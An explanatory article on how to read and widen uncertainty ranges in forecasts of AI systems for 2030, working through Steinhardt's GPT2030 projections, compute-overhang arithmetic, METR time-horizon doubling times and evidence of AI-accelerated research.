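# Uncertainty in forecasts of machine learning systems in 2030, and how to communicate a median projection

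## What does a median projection for 2030 say?

A median projection is a value that the forecaster thinks the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made one for artificial intelligence in a post on his blog, Bounded Regret, on 7 June 2023, titled *What will GPT-2030 look like?* Three months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next). Its skill at coding and writing surprised many people, and Steinhardt wanted to know what such models would be like in 2030.

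He gave the future system a name, GPT2030, and defined it as a hypothetical model with the abilities, computing resources and speed that one would project for large language models in 2030. The forecast gives it five properties:

1. It is superhuman at some specific tasks, including coding, hacking and mathematics, and potentially protein engineering.
2. It works faster than people think. Steinhardt put it at 5 times human speed in words per minute, with a range of 0.5 to 20, and thought that an operator could raise this to 125 times by paying five times as much for each unit of computation.
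3. It runs in very many copies at once. The organisation that trains it would have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of work at human speed (range: 400,000 to 10 million), and copies working at 5 times human speed could finish that work in 2.4 months.
4. Its copies share what they learn, since they are all the same network with the same internal settings. Steinhardt estimated 2,500 human years of learning in a single day.
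5. It learns from unfamiliar kinds of data as well as text and images, possibly molecular structures, network traffic, astronomical images or brain scans, and may form concepts that people lack.

Steinhardt wrote that his list might be wrong, because nobody can be sure how machine learning will look in 2030. Still, these properties were his "median bet", and even if they proved wrong, he doubted that the 2030 system would be "GPT-4 but a bit better". He asked readers to prepare for effects on the order of a trillion dollars or ten million lives, and thought it better for them to be surprised in 2023 than in 2030.

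### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

Steinhardt thinks most people forecast "GPT-4 but a bit better". They look at today's best system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable, which he calls a zeroth-order forecast. He objects that judgments about what feels reasonable are open to cognitive bias, and that they will be too low in a field moving as fast as machine learning.

Steinhardt prefers a first-order forecast, in which the forecaster measures how fast things have been improving, extends that rate, and then looks for reasons why progress might slow down or speed up. If a capacity that has doubled every year doubles seven more times, it grows 128-fold, which hardly anyone who starts from the current system will find reasonable. For GPT2030, Steinhardt extended trends in computing power, data, benchmark scores and the speed of existing models.

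The two terms come from mathematics, where a zeroth-order approximation treats a quantity as constant and a first-order one follows its slope. Steinhardt's notes for a forecasting course at Berkeley, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, stay closer to that usage. They define a zeroth-order forecast as the average of the last few similar cases and present it much more favorably. A student who plans seven hours for a homework assignment, when the last three took between 12 and 16, would do better to expect the average. The United States deported 332,227 people in 2016 and 337,287 in 2018, so a forecaster who assumed no change would have come very close. Even in the 2023 post, Steinhardt remarks in a footnote that many of the people whom ChatGPT surprised would already have been impressed by text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model with a less friendly interface. Looking carefully at existing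 models would have helped them without any extrapolation.

First-order forecasting also requires judgement, first about what to extrapolate. In February 2020, extrapolating the number of available intensive-care beds would have suggested little change. Extrapolating the number of Covid cases in a straight line would have suggested a rise, and extrapolating the logarithm of that number, which assumes exponential growth, would have suggested a much steeper one. The forecaster must also decide how long the trend can last. Tesla's revenue, an example in *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, grew about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020; at that rate it would exceed half of the US economy by 2035. The computation used in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, a pace that would have required the world's entire hardware budget in six or seven years. Steinhardt thinks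 that most people underestimate how long trends last, but in early 2022 he expected the AI trend to last only about four more years.

A footnote to the same lecture shows how much a first-order forecast depends on the growth rate. Between two editions of the course, the record for computation in a single training run had only about doubled, which suggested growth of 2 times a year instead of 10. Over seven years, growth of 2 times a year gives a factor of 128, and growth of 10 times a year gives a factor of ten million.

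### What 0.5, 5 and 20 mean

A forecast such as "5 times human speed, range 0.5 to 20" summarizes a *predictive distribution*, the probabilities that the forecaster gives to every possible value of the unknown quantity. Steinhardt published three points of his. The 5 is the *median*, the value that the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall below. The 0.5 and 20 are the 25th and 75th *percentiles*, meaning he thinks there is a 25% chance that the speed will be below 0.5 and a 75% chance that it will be below 20. The median is the 50th percentile.

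These three numbers cut the possibilities into four parts of equal probability. Steinhardt takes human thought to run at 380 words per minute, so the parts translate as follows:

| Speed relative to human thought | Words per minute | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 times | below 190 | 25% |
| 0.5 to 5 times | 190 to 1,900 | 25% |
| 5 to 20 times | 1,900 to 7,600 | 25% |
| above 20 times | above 7,600 | 25% |

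A *range* is an interval between two stated percentiles. Steinhardt gave a 50% range, which contains half of the probability. An 80% range, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, would be wider. He did not give one, and calculating it from the three percentiles he gave requires an assumption about the shape of the rest of the distribution.

The median speed in this distribution is 5, but if the curve has a single peak, the most likely speed (the *mode*) is at most 1, which is human speed. A quarter of the probability lies between 0 and 0.5, and the next quarter is spread over a range nine times as long, from 0.5 to 5, so the curve must be much higher on average in the first range than in the second. If the peak were above 1, the curve would still be rising between 0.5 and 1, and would be at least as high there as its average below 0.5. The second quarter of the probability would then all lie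 below 1. The median is higher than the mode because speeds above 5, though each is improbable, cover such a wide range that together they hold half the probability.

The mode also depends on the scale used to draw the curve. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same space, a single peak would have to lie at 1.25 or higher. The median is 5 on both scales, so it is the safer number to quote for a quantity that might vary by factors of ten.

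"Median bet" describes the speed estimate exactly but the list as a whole only loosely, because much of the forecast has no such scale. "Superhuman at mathematics" is not a number, so strictly speaking it has no median. Steinhardt dealt with this in a footnote by describing a contest in which GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego are given five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He put 50% on GPT2030 solving a larger share than the median faculty member and being quicker than the median on those it solves. For a yes-or-no question, a 50% probability is the closest equivalent to a median, since success and failure look equally likely. He put only 40% on a general-purpose model in 2030 that could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari by itself, so mastery of physical work falls just outside the median picture. He gave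 no probability for the unfamiliar kinds of data.

Speed is also different from endurance. Researchers now describe endurance by a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The 2023 forecast included an earlier version of this measure, without a success rate. Steinhardt's "very rough" guess was that GPT2030 would run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. At 5 times human speed, three eight-hour days of work take 4.8 hours, so he expected people to have to step in every several hours. A faster model would finish the same work sooner, but its time horizon would still be three days.

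### The footnote on ranges

In a footnote to the 2023 post, Steinhardt writes that the brackets run from the 25th to the 75th percentile. He calls them "probably too narrow" because he made only a *mainline forecast*, which leaves out departures from the expected course of events.

A forecaster has good *calibration* if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Even if Steinhardt's calibration were perfect, half of all outcomes should fall outside his ranges because of the percentiles he chose. If he forecast twenty unrelated quantities this way, he should expect about ten misses, around five too low and five too high. A speed of 0.4 or 25 in 2030 would therefore be an ordinary result and would not show that he had reasoned badly, just as a speed of 6 would not show that he had reasoned well. One outcome is very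 little evidence about calibration, and it takes many forecasts to estimate *coverage*, the share of outcomes that land inside the stated ranges.

Coverage can also be too high. If nineteen of the twenty outcomes fell inside 50% ranges, the forecaster would be claiming less knowledge than he had. Anyone can achieve coverage near 100% by saying that the speed will be between a thousandth of human speed and ten thousand times it, but nobody could plan around that range. *Sharpness* is how narrow the ranges are, regardless of their accuracy, and a useful forecaster needs both sharpness and good coverage.

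Steinhardt's description of his speed range fits a 50% interval rather badly. He writes in the appendix that, after more than ten hours with the data, he "wouldn't be surprised by anything from 2x slower to 20x faster". But his own percentiles imply a 50% chance of a speed outside that range, so he shouldn't be much surprised by that either. The wording would suit an 80% or 90% range better. He may not have meant anything by it, but it shows how easily even someone who teaches forecasting can make a 50% range sound like the limits of what is plausible.

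The other half of the footnote, about what a mainline forecast leaves out, draws on a problem that Steinhardt covers in his course. His *The "Other" Option* recounts an exercise in which the course staff had to predict the top scorer in American professional basketball over one week in October. He named five stars and left 23% for everybody else. Neither the winner, Ja Morant, nor the runner-up was among the five, and Steinhardt decided afterwards that "other" had deserved 60 to 70%. He could have seen this by counting teams. The league has 30, so his list left out the best player on 25 of them, and even if each of those players were only half as likely to win as LeBron James, together they would hold about two thirds of the probability. The many dull possibilities get too little weight because a particular star having a great week is easier to picture than "some random player" having one.

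This does not happen with every question. Only one or two films have a real chance of topping the box office in a given week, so a small "other" is correct there. Seven years of machine learning look more like the basketball case, because there are many ways to leave the expected path and none stands out. *Course Overview*, the introduction to the course, supports this view. It says that a few hours of practice are enough to teach people to put accurate probabilities on their intuitions, and that after that, forecasts are far off mainly because the forecaster missed an important consideration. This is a teacher's experience and not a measurement, but it fits the footnote well. Steinhardt could have handled the trends correctly and still have made the range too narrow, because it covers only the futures in which those trends are what matters.

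By his own account, we should expect fewer than half of outcomes to fall inside his ranges. He did not say how many fewer, and he published the ranges without widening them.

How wide should the ranges on a seven-year projection be if the forecaster already thinks they are too narrow? Why state a median if the outcome will almost certainly be a different number? And how should the forecaster present a system that looks nothing like current ones to readers who expect GPT-4 with a few improvements?

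## How is a 2030 projection calculated, and how wide a range does the calculation give?

The figure of 1.8 million years of work is the easiest of Steinhardt's estimates to check, because an appendix to the 2023 post gives nearly every step. Training a large model takes a huge number of chips, which the organisation can use to run the model once training is over. How much work the model can then do depends on the ratio of the compute used to train it to the compute needed to run it, which Steinhardt calls the *training overhang*.

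### Training cost and years of work

Steinhardt starts from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a chip carries out). Running it takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The computation used to train GPT-3 would therefore be enough for it to produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. Steinhardt assumes that people think at 500 tokens a minute, so a person thinking day and night would need about 3,400 years to match this output. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would take about 15,000 years.

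Steinhardt next needed an estimate of the computation used to train a leading model in 2030. Besiroglu and colleagues, who had studied more than 500 models, projected 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, forecast 2.3 × 10²⁷ for the start of 2031. The two figures differ by a factor of 20, and Steinhardt combined them by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This gives about 10²⁸ FLOP, some 33,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The geometric mean is above the smaller figure by the same factor as it is below the larger one, whereas an ordinary average, 2.5 × 10²⁸, would mostly reflect the larger figure.

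The overhang grows less than 33,000-fold because developers use some of the extra training computation to train a bigger model, which takes more computation to run. Steinhardt used the *Chinchilla scaling law*, named after a model that DeepMind described in 2022, to work out how to divide the computation between model size and training data. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens it learns from. DeepMind found that a developer with more computation does best to increase both in the same proportion. With 100 times the computation, the model should be 10 times larger and learn from 10 times as much text.

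Learning from one token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, because the network must process the token and then adjust its settings, which takes twice as much computation as the processing. The overhang is therefore about three times the number of training tokens, regardless of the network's size. For GPT-3, this relation gives 300 billion training tokens, which matches the number OpenAI used. Under the Chinchilla law, the number of tokens grows with the square root of the computing budget, so a budget 33,000 times larger means about 180 times as many tokens. This raises the overhang from 3,400 years to roughly 620,000 years.

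GPT-3 was four times larger than the optimal size under the law for the compute used to train it. A network of the optimal size would have needed a quarter of the compute to run, so Steinhardt multiplied his estimate by 4 and reached 2.5 million years.

Steinhardt then considered what would happen if developers ran out of text. In his worst case, good text is indispensable and the supply grows only 8-fold by 2030, so the overhang grows 8-fold instead of 180-fold. Developers might also get models to write new training text. In his example, a model writes 32 chains of reasoning for each problem and the developer keeps 5 of them. Each piece of training then takes 8.4 times as much computation as a single run of the model, up from 3 times. A fixed computing budget then allows only a smaller network, and the overhang rises by a factor of the square root of 2.8, to about 300-fold. He guessed an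 increase of between 12-fold and 200-fold, with a central value of 100-fold, which gives about 1.8 million years.

This last step does not quite reproduce the 1.8 million figure. Multiplying 3,400 by 4 and then by 100 gives 1.36 million, and reaching 1.8 million would take an increase of about 132-fold instead of 100-fold. The post does not explain the difference. It hardly matters when the range is 0.4 to 10 million, but it shows that the second digit of "1.8 million" is not meaningful.

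The choice of human thinking speed matters much more. Steinhardt's 380 words a minute (his 500 tokens) is an estimate for thought in its clipped inner form. The same source gives about 4,200 words a minute for thought expanded into full sentences. That figure would reduce the 1.8 million years to about 160,000, with no change in what the machines can do. Steinhardt had reasons for using the lower figure, which is close to reading and listening speeds. But his range covers only uncertainty about the machines, so a reader who doubts the conversion to human years would need to add that uncertainty separately.

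### Carrying a range through the calculation

For the uncertainty about training computation, Steinhardt went back to Metaculus, where the 75th percentile was 132 times the 25th. Taking a square root preserves order, so the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile for computation give the same percentiles for years of work. But it reduces the factor between the 25th and 75th percentiles from 132 to 11.5. Steinhardt's range at this stage was 0.8 million to 9 million years, a factor of about 11.

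The square root makes the forecast much less sensitive to its main input. If training computation in 2030 turns out 100 times higher than he assumed, the years of work rise only tenfold. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a later analysis of power, chips and other limits, estimates that data-centre campuses of the size companies were discussing for 2030 could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Steinhardt's figure is at the bottom of that range. Moving to the top would multiply his 1.8 million years by 5.5, to about 10 million, which is exactly his 75th percentile. (Epoch AI was asking what the power supply would allow, which is a different question from what developers will do.)

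The range of 0.8 to 9 million covers only uncertainty about the training budget. Steinhardt widened it "subjectively" to 0.4 to 10 million, a factor of 25, to allow for departures from the Chinchilla law as well. If the two sources of error are independent, the square of their combined width on a logarithmic scale is the sum of the squares of their separate widths. His guess of a 12-fold to 200-fold increase spans a factor of about 17. If he meant it as a 50% range, combining it with the factor of 11.5 for the training budget gives a total factor of about 41. If he meant it as an 80% range, the total is about 17. His factor of 25 lies between the two, so his judgement seems to agree reasonably well with the arithmetic, though we don't know which percentiles he had in mind.

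The usual way to convert his 50% range to an 80% or 90% range, for a quantity that grows by multiplication, is to assume a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The middle 50% of that curve extends 0.674 standard deviations to either side of the median, the middle 80% extends 1.282 and the middle 90% extends 1.645. An 80% range is therefore 1.9 times as wide as a 50% range on the logarithmic scale, which means raising the factor of 25 to the power 1.9. For a 90% range, the power is 2.44.

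| Range | Top divided by bottom | Years of work in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (published) | 25 | 400,000 to 10 million |
| 80% | about 450 | 94,000 to 43 million |
| 90% | about 2,600 | 40,000 to 100 million |

If the distribution is lognormal, the factor of 25 between 0.4 million and 10 million implies a factor of 2,600 between the ends of the 90% interval. The lognormal assumption fits the middle of the distribution, since it gives a median of 2 million, close to the published 1.8 million.

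The lognormal curve fits the lower tail less well. Steinhardt guessed in a footnote that GPT-4, which already existed, had an overhang of about 130,000 years. The curve gives about one chance in eight that the 2030 system will fall below that. This seems too high for a quantity that had grown so quickly, and a forecaster who agrees should shorten the lower tail without changing the upper one. The lognormal assumption does not fit even the middle of his estimate of GPT2030's speed, because the 25th percentile is a tenth of the median and the 75th is only four times the median.

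A range is hard to interpret without its percentiles. Steinhardt quotes Besiroglu and colleagues' range for training computation in 2030, from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10³⁰, without giving its percentiles. Years of work scale with the square root of training computation, so if this is a 50% range, the 50% range for years of work spans a factor of 77. If it is a 90% range, the 50% range for years of work spans a factor of only 6.

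### Error and the number of years ahead

A forecast for seven years ahead needs a wider range than one for next year because every year brings surprises, and they accumulate. The forecaster's measurement of past growth is also imperfect, and any error in it affects every year of the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this into a formula. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it moves by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes and extends it for *t* years. The error then has two parts:

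error = *t* × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of *t* shocks

Suppose that the shocks are independent and that each has variance *K*². The sum of *t* shocks has variance *K*² × *t*. The estimated drift, as an average of *m* changes, has variance *K*²/*m*, and multiplying an error by *t* multiplies its variance by *t*². Adding the two gives

variance of the error = *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

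The forecaster must estimate *K* from the same few data points. This multiplies the expected value of the squared error divided by the estimated *K*² by a further (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3).

The second term starts small and exceeds the first once *t* is greater than *m*. If a trend is measured over five yearly changes and extended for seven years, the shocks contribute 7 to the variance and the drift contributes 9.8, so more than half of the variance comes from not knowing the trend. With sixteen yearly changes, the drift would contribute about 3.

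Forecasters commonly fit a straight line to the data and extend it instead. In that model, the data scatter around a fixed line, so a shock in one year doesn't carry over into later years. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, particularly over short periods. They also cite earlier research in which ranges calculated from the scatter around a fitted line were too narrow.

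To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected historical costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 with a clear record of improvement. For each technology, they made forecasts from past dates, using the trend in the five yearly changes before each date, and compared them with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as *t* + *t*²/*m* predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The reason appears to be that one year of fast progress tends to follow another, so surprises cancel out less than they would in a pure random walk, where each year's shock is independent. After they applied a single correction for this to all 53 technologies, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well.

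The test is also encouraging because Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency to predict too much or too little progress over periods of up to 11 years, although progress over longer periods was slightly slower than predicted. The forecasts used no knowledge of the technologies, and the test included any changes of trend in the records.

They also found that faster technologies are less predictable. In their data, *K* is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement (both on a logarithmic scale). The price of solar panels fell about 10% a year, with a *K* of 0.15. Using 33 years of solar panel prices up to 2013, their corrected formula gives a 50% range for the 2030 price that spans a factor of only about 4. It also gives a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

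Training computation grows much faster. Steinhardt's 33,000-fold increase over ten years means growth of 2.8 times a year, or 1.04 on the logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond's relation then suggests a *K* of about 0.81, so growth in a typical year would differ from the trend by a factor of 2.2. Using ten years of past data to forecast seven years ahead, and doubling the variance as their test suggests, gives a 50% range for training computation that spans a factor of about 200. The range for years of work spans the square root of that, or 14. Metaculus users had implied factors of 132 for training computation and 11.5 for years of work.

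This comparison is rough. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, whereas training computation depends on how much companies decide to spend. Training computation is also growing a little faster than DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in their data, improved. Even so, a formula based on the history of technologies such as transistors and polyester gives a range of nearly the same width as the forecasters' range, which is some reason to think they didn't make theirs too wide out of caution.

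The formula also shows how a range should shrink as 2030 approaches. The following table is based on an assumed ten years of past data, with the range for a seven-year forecast set to Steinhardt's factor of 25.

| Years ahead | *t* + *t*²/10 | 50% range, top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 9 |
| 7 | 11.9 | 25 |
| 10 | 20 | 65 |

Extrapolating from a variable other than time probably wouldn't narrow the range much. The main alternative is Wright's law, under which costs fall as the total number of units produced grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two approaches on past technologies. In the vast majority of cases, their errors had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between two such extrapolations is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because whatever makes one wrong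 will probably make the other wrong too. The same caution applies to averaging two projections of training computation if both are based on the same charts.

### Doubling times and the end of 2030

The time horizon of AI systems is harder to project, because the trend is short and the calculation has no square root to reduce the errors. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers pay skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then have an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

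METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours. How far that would grow by the end of 2030 depends on the doubling time, which varies with the period of model releases used to calculate it. METR's January 2026 revision gives 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023, and 196 days for the whole series since 2019 (METR, 2026). The end of 2030 is about 1,780 days after mid-February 2026.

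| Doubling time | Models in the trend | Doublings by the end of 2030 | Time horizon | In working years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | 20 | 12.6 million hours | 6,300 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 13.6 | 148,000 hours | 74 |
| 196 days | since 2019 | 9.1 | 6,500 hours | 3.3 |

The highest result is about 2,000 times the lowest. All three projections start from the same system and assume steady exponential growth, and they differ only in how many past models the trend includes. After one year, the gap between the fastest and the slowest is less than a factor of 5. It then grows by the same factor each year for almost four more years, and the *t*²/*m* term describes this effect.

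There is no rule for choosing which trend to use. A longer series has more data points but includes models that developers built in very different ways, while a shorter one is closer to current practice but has a small *m*. *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported the idea when METR first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024. Data from later models strengthened the case.

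Small changes in measurement have large effects by 2030. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line through them became steeper. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the confidence interval of the old one, but by the end of 2030 the two give projections that differ by a factor of 13. The writer Dror Poleg puts the doubling time for the whole series at about 188 days, based on METR's results up to April 2026. Using 188 days instead of 196 raises the lowest projection by 30%.

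The starting value is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little basis for an upper limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". By coincidence, this range also spans a factor of 13, but an error in the starting value multiplies every later value by the same amount, so the factor would be 13 in both 2027 and 2030. The starting value adds more uncertainty than the doubling time to next year's forecast, but the doubling time matters far more for 2030.

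The table shows how sensitive the calculation is to its inputs and is not a forecast. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used for these estimates, and even the lowest result is about 400 times that limit. It is also unclear what the highest result, 6,300 years, would mean. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split into independent parts (a thousand one-hour problems in a row are still one-hour tasks), and no person could spend that long on one piece of work.

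A doubling also may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to Lee, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. Part of the fast growth in those years may have come from crossing this easier range, and models in 2030 will not be able to repeat that gain.

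METR has since begun to extend its measurements. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

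Longer test tasks will help forecasters estimate the starting value and, over time, the doubling time, but they will not by themselves show how well a trend on test tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend carries over badly. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI, in which the length of task that systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would imply. If he is right, a forecaster could pick the correct doubling time from the table and still be badly wrong about ordinary work in 2030.

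## How much wider should the range be for what the trend leaves out?

The ranges so far allow for errors in a trend's starting value and slope, but they assume that the trend continues. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about whether the trend or model behind a forecast is right.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the trend will break, and assumes that the outcome would then fall outside the range. A 50% range based on the trend would contain the outcome only 35% of the time (half of the remaining 70%). To contain it 50% of the time, the range must cover 71% of the outcomes in which the trend holds. The following table applies this adjustment to Steinhardt's estimate of 1.8 million years of work, again assuming a lognormal distribution.

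| Chance of a departure | True coverage of the published 50% range | 50% range needed, top divided by bottom | 80% range needed, top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 25 | 450 |
| 10% | 45% | 38 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 40% | 69 | no width is enough |
| 30% | 35% | 160 | no width is enough |

This is the worst case, since some departures from the trend would leave the outcome inside the range. But it shows that multiplying the width by a safety factor works only when departures are unlikely. Once their probability reaches 20%, an 80% range has to include some of the outcomes they would lead to, so the forecaster must work out what those are.

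### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems help build their successors, progress could become faster than any past trend. The most direct evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

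They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

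The main published evidence is an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these ratings little weight because they were quick answers to informal polls and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

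The evidence for the acceleration is stronger than the evidence for what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, but other causes, such as more staff or more experiments, remain possible. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the later growth look more impressive.

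Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable concern, but it means forecasters must rely on METR's judgement for the number that matters most to them.

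The effect on a 2030 forecast is large. According to Naam, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has accompanied a rise of about five points on Epoch AI's capability index, on which Anthropic's index is modelled. If that relation holds, the horizon doubles in half the time when the index rises twice as fast. Starting from METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow as follows from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030.

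| Speed relative to the old trend | Doublings in four years | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 116-fold |
| 1.3 | 8.9 | 480-fold |
| 2 | 13.7 | 13,400-fold |
| 3 | 20.6 | 1.6 million-fold |

The two ends of METR's plausible range, 1.3 and 3, differ by a factor of 2.3 in speed but about 3,200 in the result. The speed might also change. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and a 2030 forecast has to cover four years. Faster progress could also produce better AI researchers, who would speed it up further, so the upper tail has to be long.

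A forecaster could count the same acceleration twice. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, which is already half the original seven months. A forecaster who starts from 3.5 months and then doubles the speed again needs a separate reason to think that the horizon trend has accelerated since those models.

Even specialists had not expected the result. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If full-time researchers can be that far off within a year, a seven-year range that makes no allowance for such surprises is too narrow.

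### Deliberate slowdowns

Developers or governments might also decide to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

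OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it again paused training of its latest models, and would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). By late November it was releasing new models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

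If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, losing two weeks of progress lowers the 2030 value by only about 9%, while losing a year lowers it by a factor of 11. An open-ended pause could last two weeks or a year, and nobody could have predicted its length from a chart of past models.

Forecasters therefore need to say whether their numbers assume no long pause. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a long pause at 20% and thinks it would leave AI well below the level she otherwise expects. Her median for a world without a pause is then her 60th percentile overall. Her 50% range for that world runs from the 40th to the 80th percentile overall, so outcomes are twice as likely to fall below it as above it. Two forecasters could agree about the technology and the politics and still publish different medians because only one of them included the pause.

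Developers might agree to limit the quantity being forecast. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures in November on how well its models predict text after their initial training, and proposed using this measure to pace development. If developers accepted such a limit, forecasting the measure would mostly mean forecasting whether they kept to it.

### Test results and real work

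The chart may also measure something other than what matters. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an early example. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

Naam bases his doubts about time horizons on OpenAI's and Google's reports of how often AI systems succeed at internal research tasks. He puts the horizon at an 80% success rate at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's. The estimate in the original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a rapid takeoff in AI, was more than 100 times too high by the same comparison.

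Differences in familiarity with the work explain part of the gap. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, whereas a company's own specialist might do it up to ten times faster. As Naam acknowledges, METR and the *AI 2027* team knew about this. Dividing the gap by ten, the most this explanation allows, leaves a factor of about 3 to 4. The benchmark figures are also estimates calculated from general capability scores, and a five-point error would change them by a factor of two.

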